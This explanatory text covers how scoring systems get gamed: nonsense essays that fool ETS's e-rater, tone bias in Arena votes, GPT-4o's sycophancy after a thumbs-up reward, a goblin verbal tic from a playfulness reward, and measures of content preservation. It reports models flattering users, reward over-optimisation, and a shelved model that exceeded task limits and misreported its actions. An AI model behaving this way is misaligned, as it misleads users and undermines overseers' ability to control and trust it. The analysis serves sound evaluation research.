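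Students can't run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise text beforehand. Shell text is a memorised frame that suits almost any topic, with gaps for a few topic words. An invented example is "The question of ___ has divided thoughtful people for generations, and any serious answer must weigh both sides." Such text is correct, well organised and easy to prepare, and it makes the essay longer.

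Human readers sometimes notice such text because they see many essays in a row. Perelman cites a case from Brooklyn College, where a whole batch of papers used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. A program that marks each essay separately cannot detect this repetition.

Researchers at ETS found that e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than people did. They suggested that one reason might be that coaching schools have students memorise long passages, which e-rater scores highly but human markers recognise as somewhat off topic. Another possible reason, which Perelman mentions, is that e-rater misses many mistakes with "a" and "the". Both could contribute, so the gap doesn't show how much memorised text raises marks.

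### How the testing company responded

ETS runs separate tests, which it calls advisories, alongside the score. They flag essays that are off topic, very repetitive, copied from the question, too long or too short, or oddly structured. In an important exam, a flagged essay usually goes to a person. If nobody is available, as on a practice website, the program can withhold the mark or return a 0.

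This is a paired-metric check, with the mark as the target metric and the advisories as guards. But the existing advisories flagged none of the 106,239 BABEL essays, because they were not designed to detect fluent nonsense.

Cahill and colleagues therefore built an advisory for BABEL. They collected genuine exam essays with e-rater marks similar to those of the BABEL essays, so that a classifier could not tell the two groups apart by their marks. They trained the classifier on 80% of the essays and tested it on the rest. In the test, it correctly identified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 genuine ones.

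The classifier used the same measurements as e-rater. It could succeed where e-rater failed because BABEL essays have extreme values on several of those measurements. On vocabulary, for example, the values for BABEL and genuine essays did not overlap. E-rater's sum gives credit for rare words even when an essay has far more of them than any student would use. The classifier had learned what genuine essays look like, so it could treat the same excess as a sign that an essay was not genuine.

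Keeping the advisory separate from the mark probably helped too, because long words and clean grammar can't make up for failing a separate test. They could make up for poor coherence in the 2016 version of e-rater, which added coherence into the overall mark.

An advisory is of little use if it also flags many honest students, so Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged 90 across five tasks, or about one essay in 4,800. The figure of 76 in their abstract covers only one of those tasks. Human markers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 the lowest mark of 1, and given one a 2. Nearly all the false alarms were therefore on very weak essays, which a person would have checked anyway in an important exam.

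The test essays came from the same generator as the training essays, so despite the perfect detection rate, unfamiliar text could still get past the advisory, as with the Sudoku classifiers. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some of the older advisories were more consistent than others at picking out essays that e-rater was likely to mark differently from people.

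Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general test that measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the tasks, even the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive genuine ones. On the fifth, where students compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. A cut-off strict enough to catch most of the nonsense on that task would also flag many honest students' essays.

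Perelman's main objection to the BABEL advisory is that it "solves a problem that does not exist". BABEL was a demonstration, and the real danger is that students will learn to pad their essays and memorise impressive words, which the advisory probably won't detect. He argues that if a machine marks important exams, teachers will have to teach this kind of writing.

Cahill and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that ETS has to keep looking for new tricks and improve what e-rater measures. But they describe BABEL as an extreme case that students are unlikely to imitate, and they doubt that an essay with only a little nonsense would fool the program as easily. An earlier ETS study offers some support. Replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of the marks unchanged. Perelman replies that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, far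 fewer than a well-coached student could add.

The 5% study suggests that small changes are fairly harmless, and the BABEL essays show that large ones can fool the scorer. A coached student's essay would fall between the two, where neither experiment offers much evidence. For now, a human marker protects against padding and shell text better than the BABEL advisory does.

Language models have since made it much easier to produce a fluent essay on any topic. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that e-rater has limitations when marking essays that such models wrote or heavily influenced. ETS says this matters mainly for unsupervised assignments, since supervised exams can restrict access to AI. The BABEL advisory is unlikely to help with unsupervised assignments, because essays from current models usually make sense.

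## Three cases from public chatbots: emotional tone in votes, flattery and goblins

Users can also score a chatbot, by voting for one reply over another or by clicking a thumbs-up. On the comparison website Arena, voters favoured cheerful replies, a preference developers could exploit. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained a model partly on users' approval, and the model began to flatter them. OpenAI also rewarded a playful style, and over several models, goblins began to appear in replies. Arena has released votes and code, so outsiders can check much of its analysis. The evidence for the flattery and goblin cases comes mainly from OpenAI, although journalists have investigated the flattery case independently.

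### Cheerful replies and Arena votes

Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, shows people replies to their prompt from two unnamed models and asks which reply is better. A model that wins more often gets a higher Arena Score. A high rank is valuable publicity, so the votes reward developers even though the site doesn't train models.

The score comes from a formula much like the one for reward models:

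P(left model wins) = σ(β_left − β_right)

Each β is the strength of one model, and σ again turns log odds into a probability. Logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues examined how tone affected these votes. A model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into five groups, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this comes from prompts like "Roast me", where a polite reply doesn't do what the user asked.

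These percentages don't show how much tone itself contributed, because the models that write cheerfully may also be better, or write longer replies. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had already dealt with the same problem for length and formatting by adding terms to the formula:

P(left model wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + …)

Each *z* is the difference between the two replies in one feature, and its γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. For length, *z* is the difference in tokens divided by the two replies' total tokens. For replies of 500 and 520 tokens, *z* is 20/1,020, or 0.02, while for replies of 20 and 40 tokens it is 20/60, or 0.33.

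Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes in a very positive tone and beats the neutral one 64% of the time. Without a term for tone, the regression gives the cheerful model a higher β. With the term, it can estimate the effect of tone using votes on models that are cheerful in some replies and neutral in others. If those models win more often when they are cheerful, the regression attributes much of the gap to γ instead of β, and the two models are closer in the ranking.

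Chen and colleagues added the five tone groups and the number of emojis to the features Li and colleagues had used. They then reran the regression with only tone and emojis.

| Tone of reply | Wins against neutral | Coefficient γ, all features | Coefficient γ, tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 59% | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | – | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
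| Negative | 36% | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | 54% | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

The coefficient for a very positive tone was about a third smaller when the regression included length and formatting. This suggests that cheerful replies win partly because they are also longer or better formatted. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.2381, about eight times that of a very positive tone. The coefficient for emojis was slightly negative (−0.0039), so they don't seem to have won votes on their own.

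With all the features included, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which wrote in a more subdued style, rose.

Meta's model also showed how a developer could use such preferences. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version had ranked second on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Meta released the public version, users noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on the site. Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to AI News, Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality". Arena then tested the public version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

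The ordinary Arena Score didn't reveal the problem because it counts only wins. Users found it by comparing the two versions, and the experimental version's lower rank under the regression was also a warning sign. But the two versions may have differed in more than tone, so the gap between them shows the effect of tuning for votes in general. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that developers have had unequal access to Arena and that this makes it easier for some to overfit their models to it.

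Chen and colleagues caution that positive replies may also tend to be better ones. If good models are often friendly, like the chatbot that writes Reply B to the customer with the broken order, the regression could rank them too low. A sharp drop in the controlled ranking is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model, but the ranking doesn't measure true quality. To separate tone from quality, researchers need an experiment that changes only the tone, as in the warmth training study described in a later section.

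Chen and colleagues said that Arena would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which begins in July 2025, doesn't list this change, so Arena either made it earlier or never did. In August 2025 Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula after noticing that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added terms for two new biases, one of which favoured the model on the left. According to LLM Reference, a third-party listing, the text leaderboard's default view controlled for style in October 2026.

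### A reward for approval makes GPT-4o flatter its users

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. A week later, OpenAI published its early assessment of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also used more recent training data and changed the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

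OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its rewards, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The primary reward gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward makes up a share *w* of the total, the replies earn

honest: 0.7 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.2*w*

The flattering reply gets a higher reward when *w* exceeds 0.2. Training can therefore push a model towards flattery even when nearly 80% of the reward comes from a scorer that ranks the honest reply higher.

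In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the thumbs reward was easy to over-optimise. He notes that people usually click thumbs-down in frustration, but it is less clear who clicks thumbs-up, or why. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the reply. On Arena, the voter also wrote the prompt, and with thumbs data the judge is often the person the reply flatters.

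The update did well on the measures that OpenAI used to decide whether to release it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their behaviour with that of other users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and those who got it were more likely to return to ChatGPT the next day.

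OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. The chatbot called users geniuses and told one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

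Neither the offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) nor the A/B tests had revealed the problem. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B tests were also poorly suited to detecting flattery because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used as a reward. They could show whether users approved of the new version, but not whether flattery was the reason.

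Some expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in the A/B tests liked it. OpenAI says that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more precise warning than its own account suggests.

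Restoring the earlier version, GG, did not solve the whole problem. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could have shown that HH was worse, but not that GG was already too flattering.

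### What OpenAI changed about its launches

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the reversal, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account in May, it said it would treat hallucination (made-up facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, and would act on testers' judgement even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

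There is good evidence that OpenAI started to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a document reporting the company's tests of the model, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, a score of 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) added more tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

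The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same scorer was used for both training and testing, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. Outside research is therefore useful, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays two findings from the Wall Street Journal. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less often fed users' possible delusions or made them overly dependent on the chatbot. Neither finding is about sycophancy alone, but both show improvement, as OpenAI's figures do.

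It is harder to establish whether a bad result can stop a popular model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. But the overview, a summary of a longer system card, focuses on cyberattacks, misuse and unauthorised actions and does not mention sycophancy.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a follow-up model planned for release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks. But it did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks or tell users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described safety decisions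 as involving a trade-off.

This decision was a paired-metric check, since a gain on one measure did not make up for failures on others. OpenAI had made the opposite choice in April 2025. Deception was also one of the problems it had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch. However, a model that exceeds its authority is a more obvious danger than one that gives too many compliments, so we can't infer from this decision whether OpenAI would hold back a well-liked model for flattery.

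The company still has a commercial reason to please users. Some of them found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing declining use. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. By then, a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. The courts have not yet decided what role the chatbot played. GPT-4o was also in use for far longer than the April update, which lasted only a few days.

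### A reward for playfulness fills ChatGPT with goblins

In the goblin case, OpenAI used a special reward during reinforcement learning to encourage replies in the style of "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The system prompt for Nerdy described a wise and enthusiastic mentor who used language playfully. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains what followed.

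After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. OpenAI doesn't say how common they had been before, and it writes that the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase.

OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it, so a general internet fashion for goblins was an unlikely explanation.

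To find the cause, OpenAI compared replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the replies with one of these words. That percentage measures how widespread the bias was, but not how much higher the scores were.

The goblin metaphors spread much as "conduct" did in the translation experiment by Pang and colleagues, but "conduct" made sentences wrong, while a goblin metaphor may really be playful. The scorer could have been right about each reply and still have produced a tiresome habit, because it had no way to lower the score of a joke that the model had already used thousands of times.

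The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had given the reward only when the prompt was present. The same network writes all of ChatGPT's replies, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. OpenAI tracked replies with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both, though from a much lower level without the prompt.

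Reused training data probably spread the habit further. Developers often fine-tune a model on replies that an earlier version wrote. If those replies include rewarded jokes about goblins, the next model learns to write such jokes without any reward, and its own replies may become training data too. Suppose the word "goblin" appeared in one of every 1,000 replies and each round made it 50% more common. After five rounds, it would appear in about one in 130.

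OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. This is strong evidence that the habit could outlast the Nerdy personality, where it began. The comparison doesn't show how much reused data contributed, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without those examples.

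No evaluation flagged the problem, because no test score fell and no training measure jumped. OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. Tests that grade one reply at a time miss this kind of repetition, just as e-rater misses phrases that recur across a batch of essays.

Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. The count worked only because someone already knew which words to look for.

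A rising count also doesn't prove that a word is a tic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the situation calls for, and recommends comparing its frequency with that in similar texts. OpenAI's search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

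OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in Codex's published prompt, days before OpenAI explained why it was there.

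## Checking relevance: does the text still say what it should?

OpenAI could find mentions of goblins by counting words, but that method can't show whether a cheerful reply answers the question. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in sentiment transfer, the task of turning a negative review into a positive one (or the reverse) while keeping its content. They can compare every output with its source text.

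"Content" here means everything except the reviewer's opinion, so a system that changes "the soup was cold" to "the soup was hot" succeeds even though it reverses the claim. An online shop couldn't accept that in its replies, but this definition is convenient for studying relevance because we only have to check whether the text is still about the soup.

### Why tone accuracy was not enough

The first systems had only one automatic test, in which a classifier judged the tone of each output. The score was the share of outputs with the desired tone. According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019), researchers added measures of content preservation and fluency after they realised that a high score did not guarantee either.

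*Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* (Pang and Gimpel, 2018) shows how the output for one complaint, about "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word", changed as such a system was trained. After half a pass through the training data, the system produced "the food is the best and the food is the", and tone accuracy was 87%. After seven and a half passes, it produced "the host that walked through to the table and are quite perfect!", which still mentions the host. Tone accuracy had fallen to 58%, while a measure of similarity to the source had risen from 0.65 to 0.81. A developer choosing between these two versions by tone accuracy alone would have kept the earlier one, whose output is about food instead of the host.

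People notice lost content even when a classifier detects the right style. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) tested two leading systems that rewrite informal sentences as formal ones or the reverse. A classifier found the desired style in about 78% of the outputs, but human raters accepted fewer than 25% as paraphrases of the source.

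The ungrammatical sentence about the host ("are quite perfect") also shows why fluency needs its own test. Most researchers who tested fluency used perplexity, which is low when the wording is predictable. Nonsense can also have low perplexity, as in the question-writing experiment, so Pang and Gimpel penalize high perplexity and also abnormally low perplexity. Krishna and colleagues instead used a classifier trained on sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or not. Only 10 of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed had tested fluency.

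The three tests have since become standard. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines a successful output as one that differs in style from the source, keeps the source's content and reads as if a person wrote it.

None of these tests is enough on its own, as two useless systems show. Suppose the source is "The waiter was rude and the soup was cold." The first system copies every review unchanged, so it keeps all of the content but never changes the tone. The second always prints "Great food and great service!", which has a perfect tone but ignores the source. Both produce fluent sentences, so the fluency test catches neither.

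Pang compared the outputs of several systems with 1,000 human rewrites of the same Yelp reviews. The copying system scored 31.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the human rewrites, while the best real system scored 22.5. But the classifier detected the desired tone in only 2.4% of the copies.

Real systems can also drift towards the stock sentence. In *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Narasimhan, Dey and Desarkar, 2022), the system with the best tone accuracy on Yelp, 81.9%, had a word overlap of only 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another system scored about five points lower on tone accuracy but had more than three times the overlap. A developer couldn't choose between the systems from either number alone, and averaging the scores causes other problems, which a later section covers.

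### Three ways to measure what a rewrite keeps

The simplest content measure counts shared words. BLEU, the measure from the translation experiments, calculates what share of the output's words also appear in the source, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It multiplies these shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score for outputs shorter than the source. The example below stops at two-word sequences to keep the arithmetic short.

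Take the rewrite "The waiter was friendly and the soup was hot." Seven of its nine words appear in the source, as do five of its eight two-word sequences (such as "the soup" but not "was hot"). The score is

√(7/9 × 5/8) = 0.70

This rewrite is as good as the task allows, but it loses almost a third of the score because it replaces "rude" and "cold". Any correct change of tone has to replace some words, so it will always overlap less with the original than a copy does.

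A second measure compares meanings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Pang and Gimpel use embeddings of 300 numbers and average them over the words in a sentence, giving rare words more weight. To get a word's weight, they divide the number of sentences in the collection by the number that contain the word, then take the natural logarithm. If "the" appears in 600 of 1,000 sentences and "soup" in 10, their weights are about 0.5 and 4.6, so "soup" counts about nine times as much.

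The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their averages. To see how it works, imagine that an average had only two numbers, one for the subject and one for the tone. If the source is (4, −1) and the rewrite is (4, 1), then

cosine = (4 × 4 − 1 × 1) / (√17 × √17) = 15/17 = 0.88

A copy would score 1. The change of tone still lowers the score, but a rewrite no longer loses points for using synonyms. Real embeddings don't separate subject and tone this neatly. Also, "soup" and "pizza" appear in similar sentences, so swapping one for the other may lower the similarity only slightly.

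A third approach, masking, removes the tone words before comparing the texts. Pang describes a version in which a program replaces every word on a list of style words with the same placeholder. The source and the rewrite both become "The waiter was ▢ and the soup was ▢," so their overlap rises from 0.70 to 1.

The table applies plain and masked overlap to five possible outputs, assuming that the list contains all the tone words.

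| Output | Positive tone? | Word overlap | Overlap after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter was rude and the soup was cold. | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The waiter was friendly and the soup was hot. | Yes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The waiter was friendly and the pizza was hot. | Yes | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Our waiter was lovely and served the soup hot. | Yes | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Great food and great service! | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

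Both measures correctly rank the stock sentence last. But they also rank the pizza sentence above the one about a lovely waiter who served hot soup, which has the right content in different words. Masking removes the penalty for changing the tone, but not for rephrasing the rest.

Masking also depends on listing the right words, and a word's tone can change with context. "Cold" is a criticism when it describes soup but praise when it describes beer. A program that compiles the list may also include words that are merely more common in one group of texts. Pang gives the example of a system that turns Dickens into modern prose. The name "Oliver" is so typical of Dickens that a classifier would treat it as style and mask it, so the measure would miss a rewrite that changed Oliver to Karl. Pang considers Yelp reviews unusually easy to mask because a simple classifier can distinguish most of their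 tone words from the rest.

### How well the measures match human readers

Two studies from 2025 compared such measures with human ratings of content. Both report correlations. A correlation of 1 means the measure and the ratings rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means the measure tends to be higher for worse rewrites.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that older tests had been too easy. In existing collections, a rewrite that kept the content usually also kept most of the words, so even a crude count of shared words would agree with human judgments. They made a new test set of 500 rewrites, writing 100 themselves and generating the rest with GPT-4o-mini. Each source sentence has one rewrite that keeps the content but changes the style a lot, and another that stays close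 to the original wording but contains an error, such as a swapped, missing or invented detail.

For example, in one headline the president of China is having lunch with the Brazilian president. In the good rewrite, the two presidents strengthen "important ties over lunch", while in the bad one the president of China enjoys lunch with the Brazilian first lady. Three people rated every rewrite from 1 to 5 for content and for style, and they agreed well on content.

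*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary outputs instead of deliberate errors. The rewrites came from GPT-3.5, two smaller language models and some older specialised systems. They covered sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and removing toxic language in English and Hindi.

The table gives the main correlations for measures that compare a rewrite with its source. The first three columns of numbers are from Pauli and colleagues, and the last is from Mukherjee and colleagues. BERTScore compares individual words using embeddings that depend on context. BLEURT is the learned score used as a reward in the German translation experiment described earlier. The model judge was a Llama 3 model in the first study and GPT-4 in the second.

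| Measure | Existing rewrites, five collections | New test set | New test set, sentiment only | Ordinary English sentiment rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.82 | 0.24 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Masked BLEU | – | – | – | 0.21 |
| Masked embedding similarity | – | – | – | 0.36 |
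| Model judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The choice of measure hardly seems to matter on existing rewrites, but on the new test set, only the model judge's scores still closely match human judgments. For sentiment, BLEU mostly gives the wrong rewrite the higher score. BLEU's −0.82 comes from only 50 rewrites and is partly a result of the design, since Pauli and colleagues deliberately paired good content with many changed words. It shows that BLEU can fail badly, but not how often it would fail on a typical batch.

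Pauli and colleagues also tried their own measure, in which a language model estimates how likely each word in the rewrite would be if the instruction had been to change the style, to paraphrase the source or to repeat it. The measure takes the highest of the three probabilities, so a word counts against the rewrite only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. This worked fairly well on the whole test set (0.57) but not on sentiment (0.09).

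The judge's lower figure in the last column is based on outputs and ratings from an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek, 2024), in which people rated 50 outputs from each of six systems. The average content ratings for English were between 4.78 and 4.98 out of 5. If nearly every rewrite gets top marks, a measure has few differences to detect, and a handful of bad rewrites can determine the correlation. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared rankings instead of raw scores, the correlation for embedding similarity fell from 0.54 to 0.27, below GPT-4's 0.36.

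The same six systems had BLEU scores of 38 to 47 out of 100 against their sources, even though people thought they had kept almost all of the content. A developer who required a score of, say, 60 would have rejected all six.

Masking did not help as much as the soup example suggests. Mukherjee and colleagues write that it brought slight improvements, but their own results for sentiment show lower correlations with masking in all three languages, so it is hard to recommend on this evidence. Perhaps the lists of tone words were imperfect, or the masks removed words that mattered to readers.

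The model judge is the most reliable measure overall, but its reliability varies by dataset. When Pauli and colleagues tried four versions of its instructions, the correlation stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 on the new test set but ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 on an older collection of Yelp rewrites, where BLEU reached 0.50. Their results give the judge's size as 70 billion parameters, but an appendix names an 8-billion-parameter model, so it's unclear how large a judge needs to be. Embedding similarity takes little compute and is still useful for flagging outputs that have lost the subject completely, but it shouldn't be used to choose between two reasonable rewrites.

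Model judges also did well on tone and fluency. For English sentiment, GPT-4's tone ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.51 for a trained classifier. For fluency, the correlation was 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for GPT-2's perplexity.

### Replies without a source text

A chatbot's reply has no source text whose meaning it must preserve. Word overlap with the customer's question is a poor measure of its relevance, because a good answer often shares few words with the question. Reply A explains how to return a broken order without using the words "broken" or "return", while a useless reply such as "I'm so sorry your order arrived broken, and I'd love to help you return it!" uses both.

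A developer can instead ask a model judge whether the reply answers the question. The two 2025 studies support this only indirectly, since their judges compared rewrites with sources. But the judges succeeded where similarity measures failed because they had instructions about what could change and what had to stay. An instruction for the shop might be:

*Read the customer's question and the reply. Ignore how friendly, polite or enthusiastic the reply is. Copy out the words that answer the question, if there are any. Pass the reply if a customer who read only those words would know what to do next. Otherwise, fail it.*

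A pass-or-fail verdict suits a guard metric better than a mark out of ten, because a little warmth can turn a 6 into a 7 without anybody being able to say what improved. People can also label replies as pass or fail fairly quickly, which makes the judge easier to check. If the judge copies out the answer before giving its verdict, the developer can see which text the verdict was meant to rest on. The judge should copy the return instructions from replies A and B, and copy nothing from C, which consists of thanks. This step may not make the verdicts more accurate. Pauli and colleagues tested reworded instructions, including some that asked for an explanation, and none was consistently better than the original.

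The instruction to ignore tone may not work completely either, because flattery strongly swayed the model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. The developer can check this with pairs of replies that differ only in tone. She submits Reply B with and without its apology and thanks, then submits a reply that doesn't answer the question, with and without the same apology and thanks. If the verdict changes within either pair, tone is still affecting the judge.

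Other errors are easy to predict. The judge may pass a reply that repeats the customer's problem in detail but offers no solution. It may fail a reply for being short, although "Yes" is a complete answer to "Do you deliver to Norway?" If the customer asks two things, it may pass a reply that answers only one. People also find some replies hard to judge, such as a request for the order number or a justified refusal, so the developer has to decide in advance whether these pass. A confident wrong answer will often pass, because a judge without the shop's return policy can't detect that a reply gives the deadline as 90 days instead of 30. Catching such mistakes requires a separate accuracy check.

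### Testing the judge on human labels

To measure how often these errors occur, the developer needs replies that people have labelled. The labellers should use the same definition of a pass as the judge, without seeing its verdicts or the tone scores. At least two people should label each reply, because if they often disagree, the definition is probably too vague for a judge to apply.

Suppose people label 200 replies and find that 160 answer the question and 40 don't. The judge passes 152 of the 160 good replies and 12 of the 40 bad ones, so it matches the human labels on 180 replies, or 90%. Because most of the replies are good, a judge that passed everything would still match 80% of the labels. The developer should therefore report separately that the judge fails 5% of good replies and passes 30% of bad ones.

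These errors make a decline in relevance look smaller than it is. If a share *t* of a chatbot's replies really answer the question, the share that passes is

pass rate = 0.95*t* + 0.30(1 − *t*) = 0.30 + 0.65*t*

A fall in *t* from 95% to 85% lowers the pass rate from 91.75% to 85.25%, so a ten-point drop looks like a drop of 6.5 points. The developer can correct for this by subtracting 0.30 from the pass rate and dividing by 0.65. The 30% is only a rough estimate, however, because it comes from 40 bad replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 18% and 45%. She can narrow this range by labelling more bad replies, including some she writes for the purpose.

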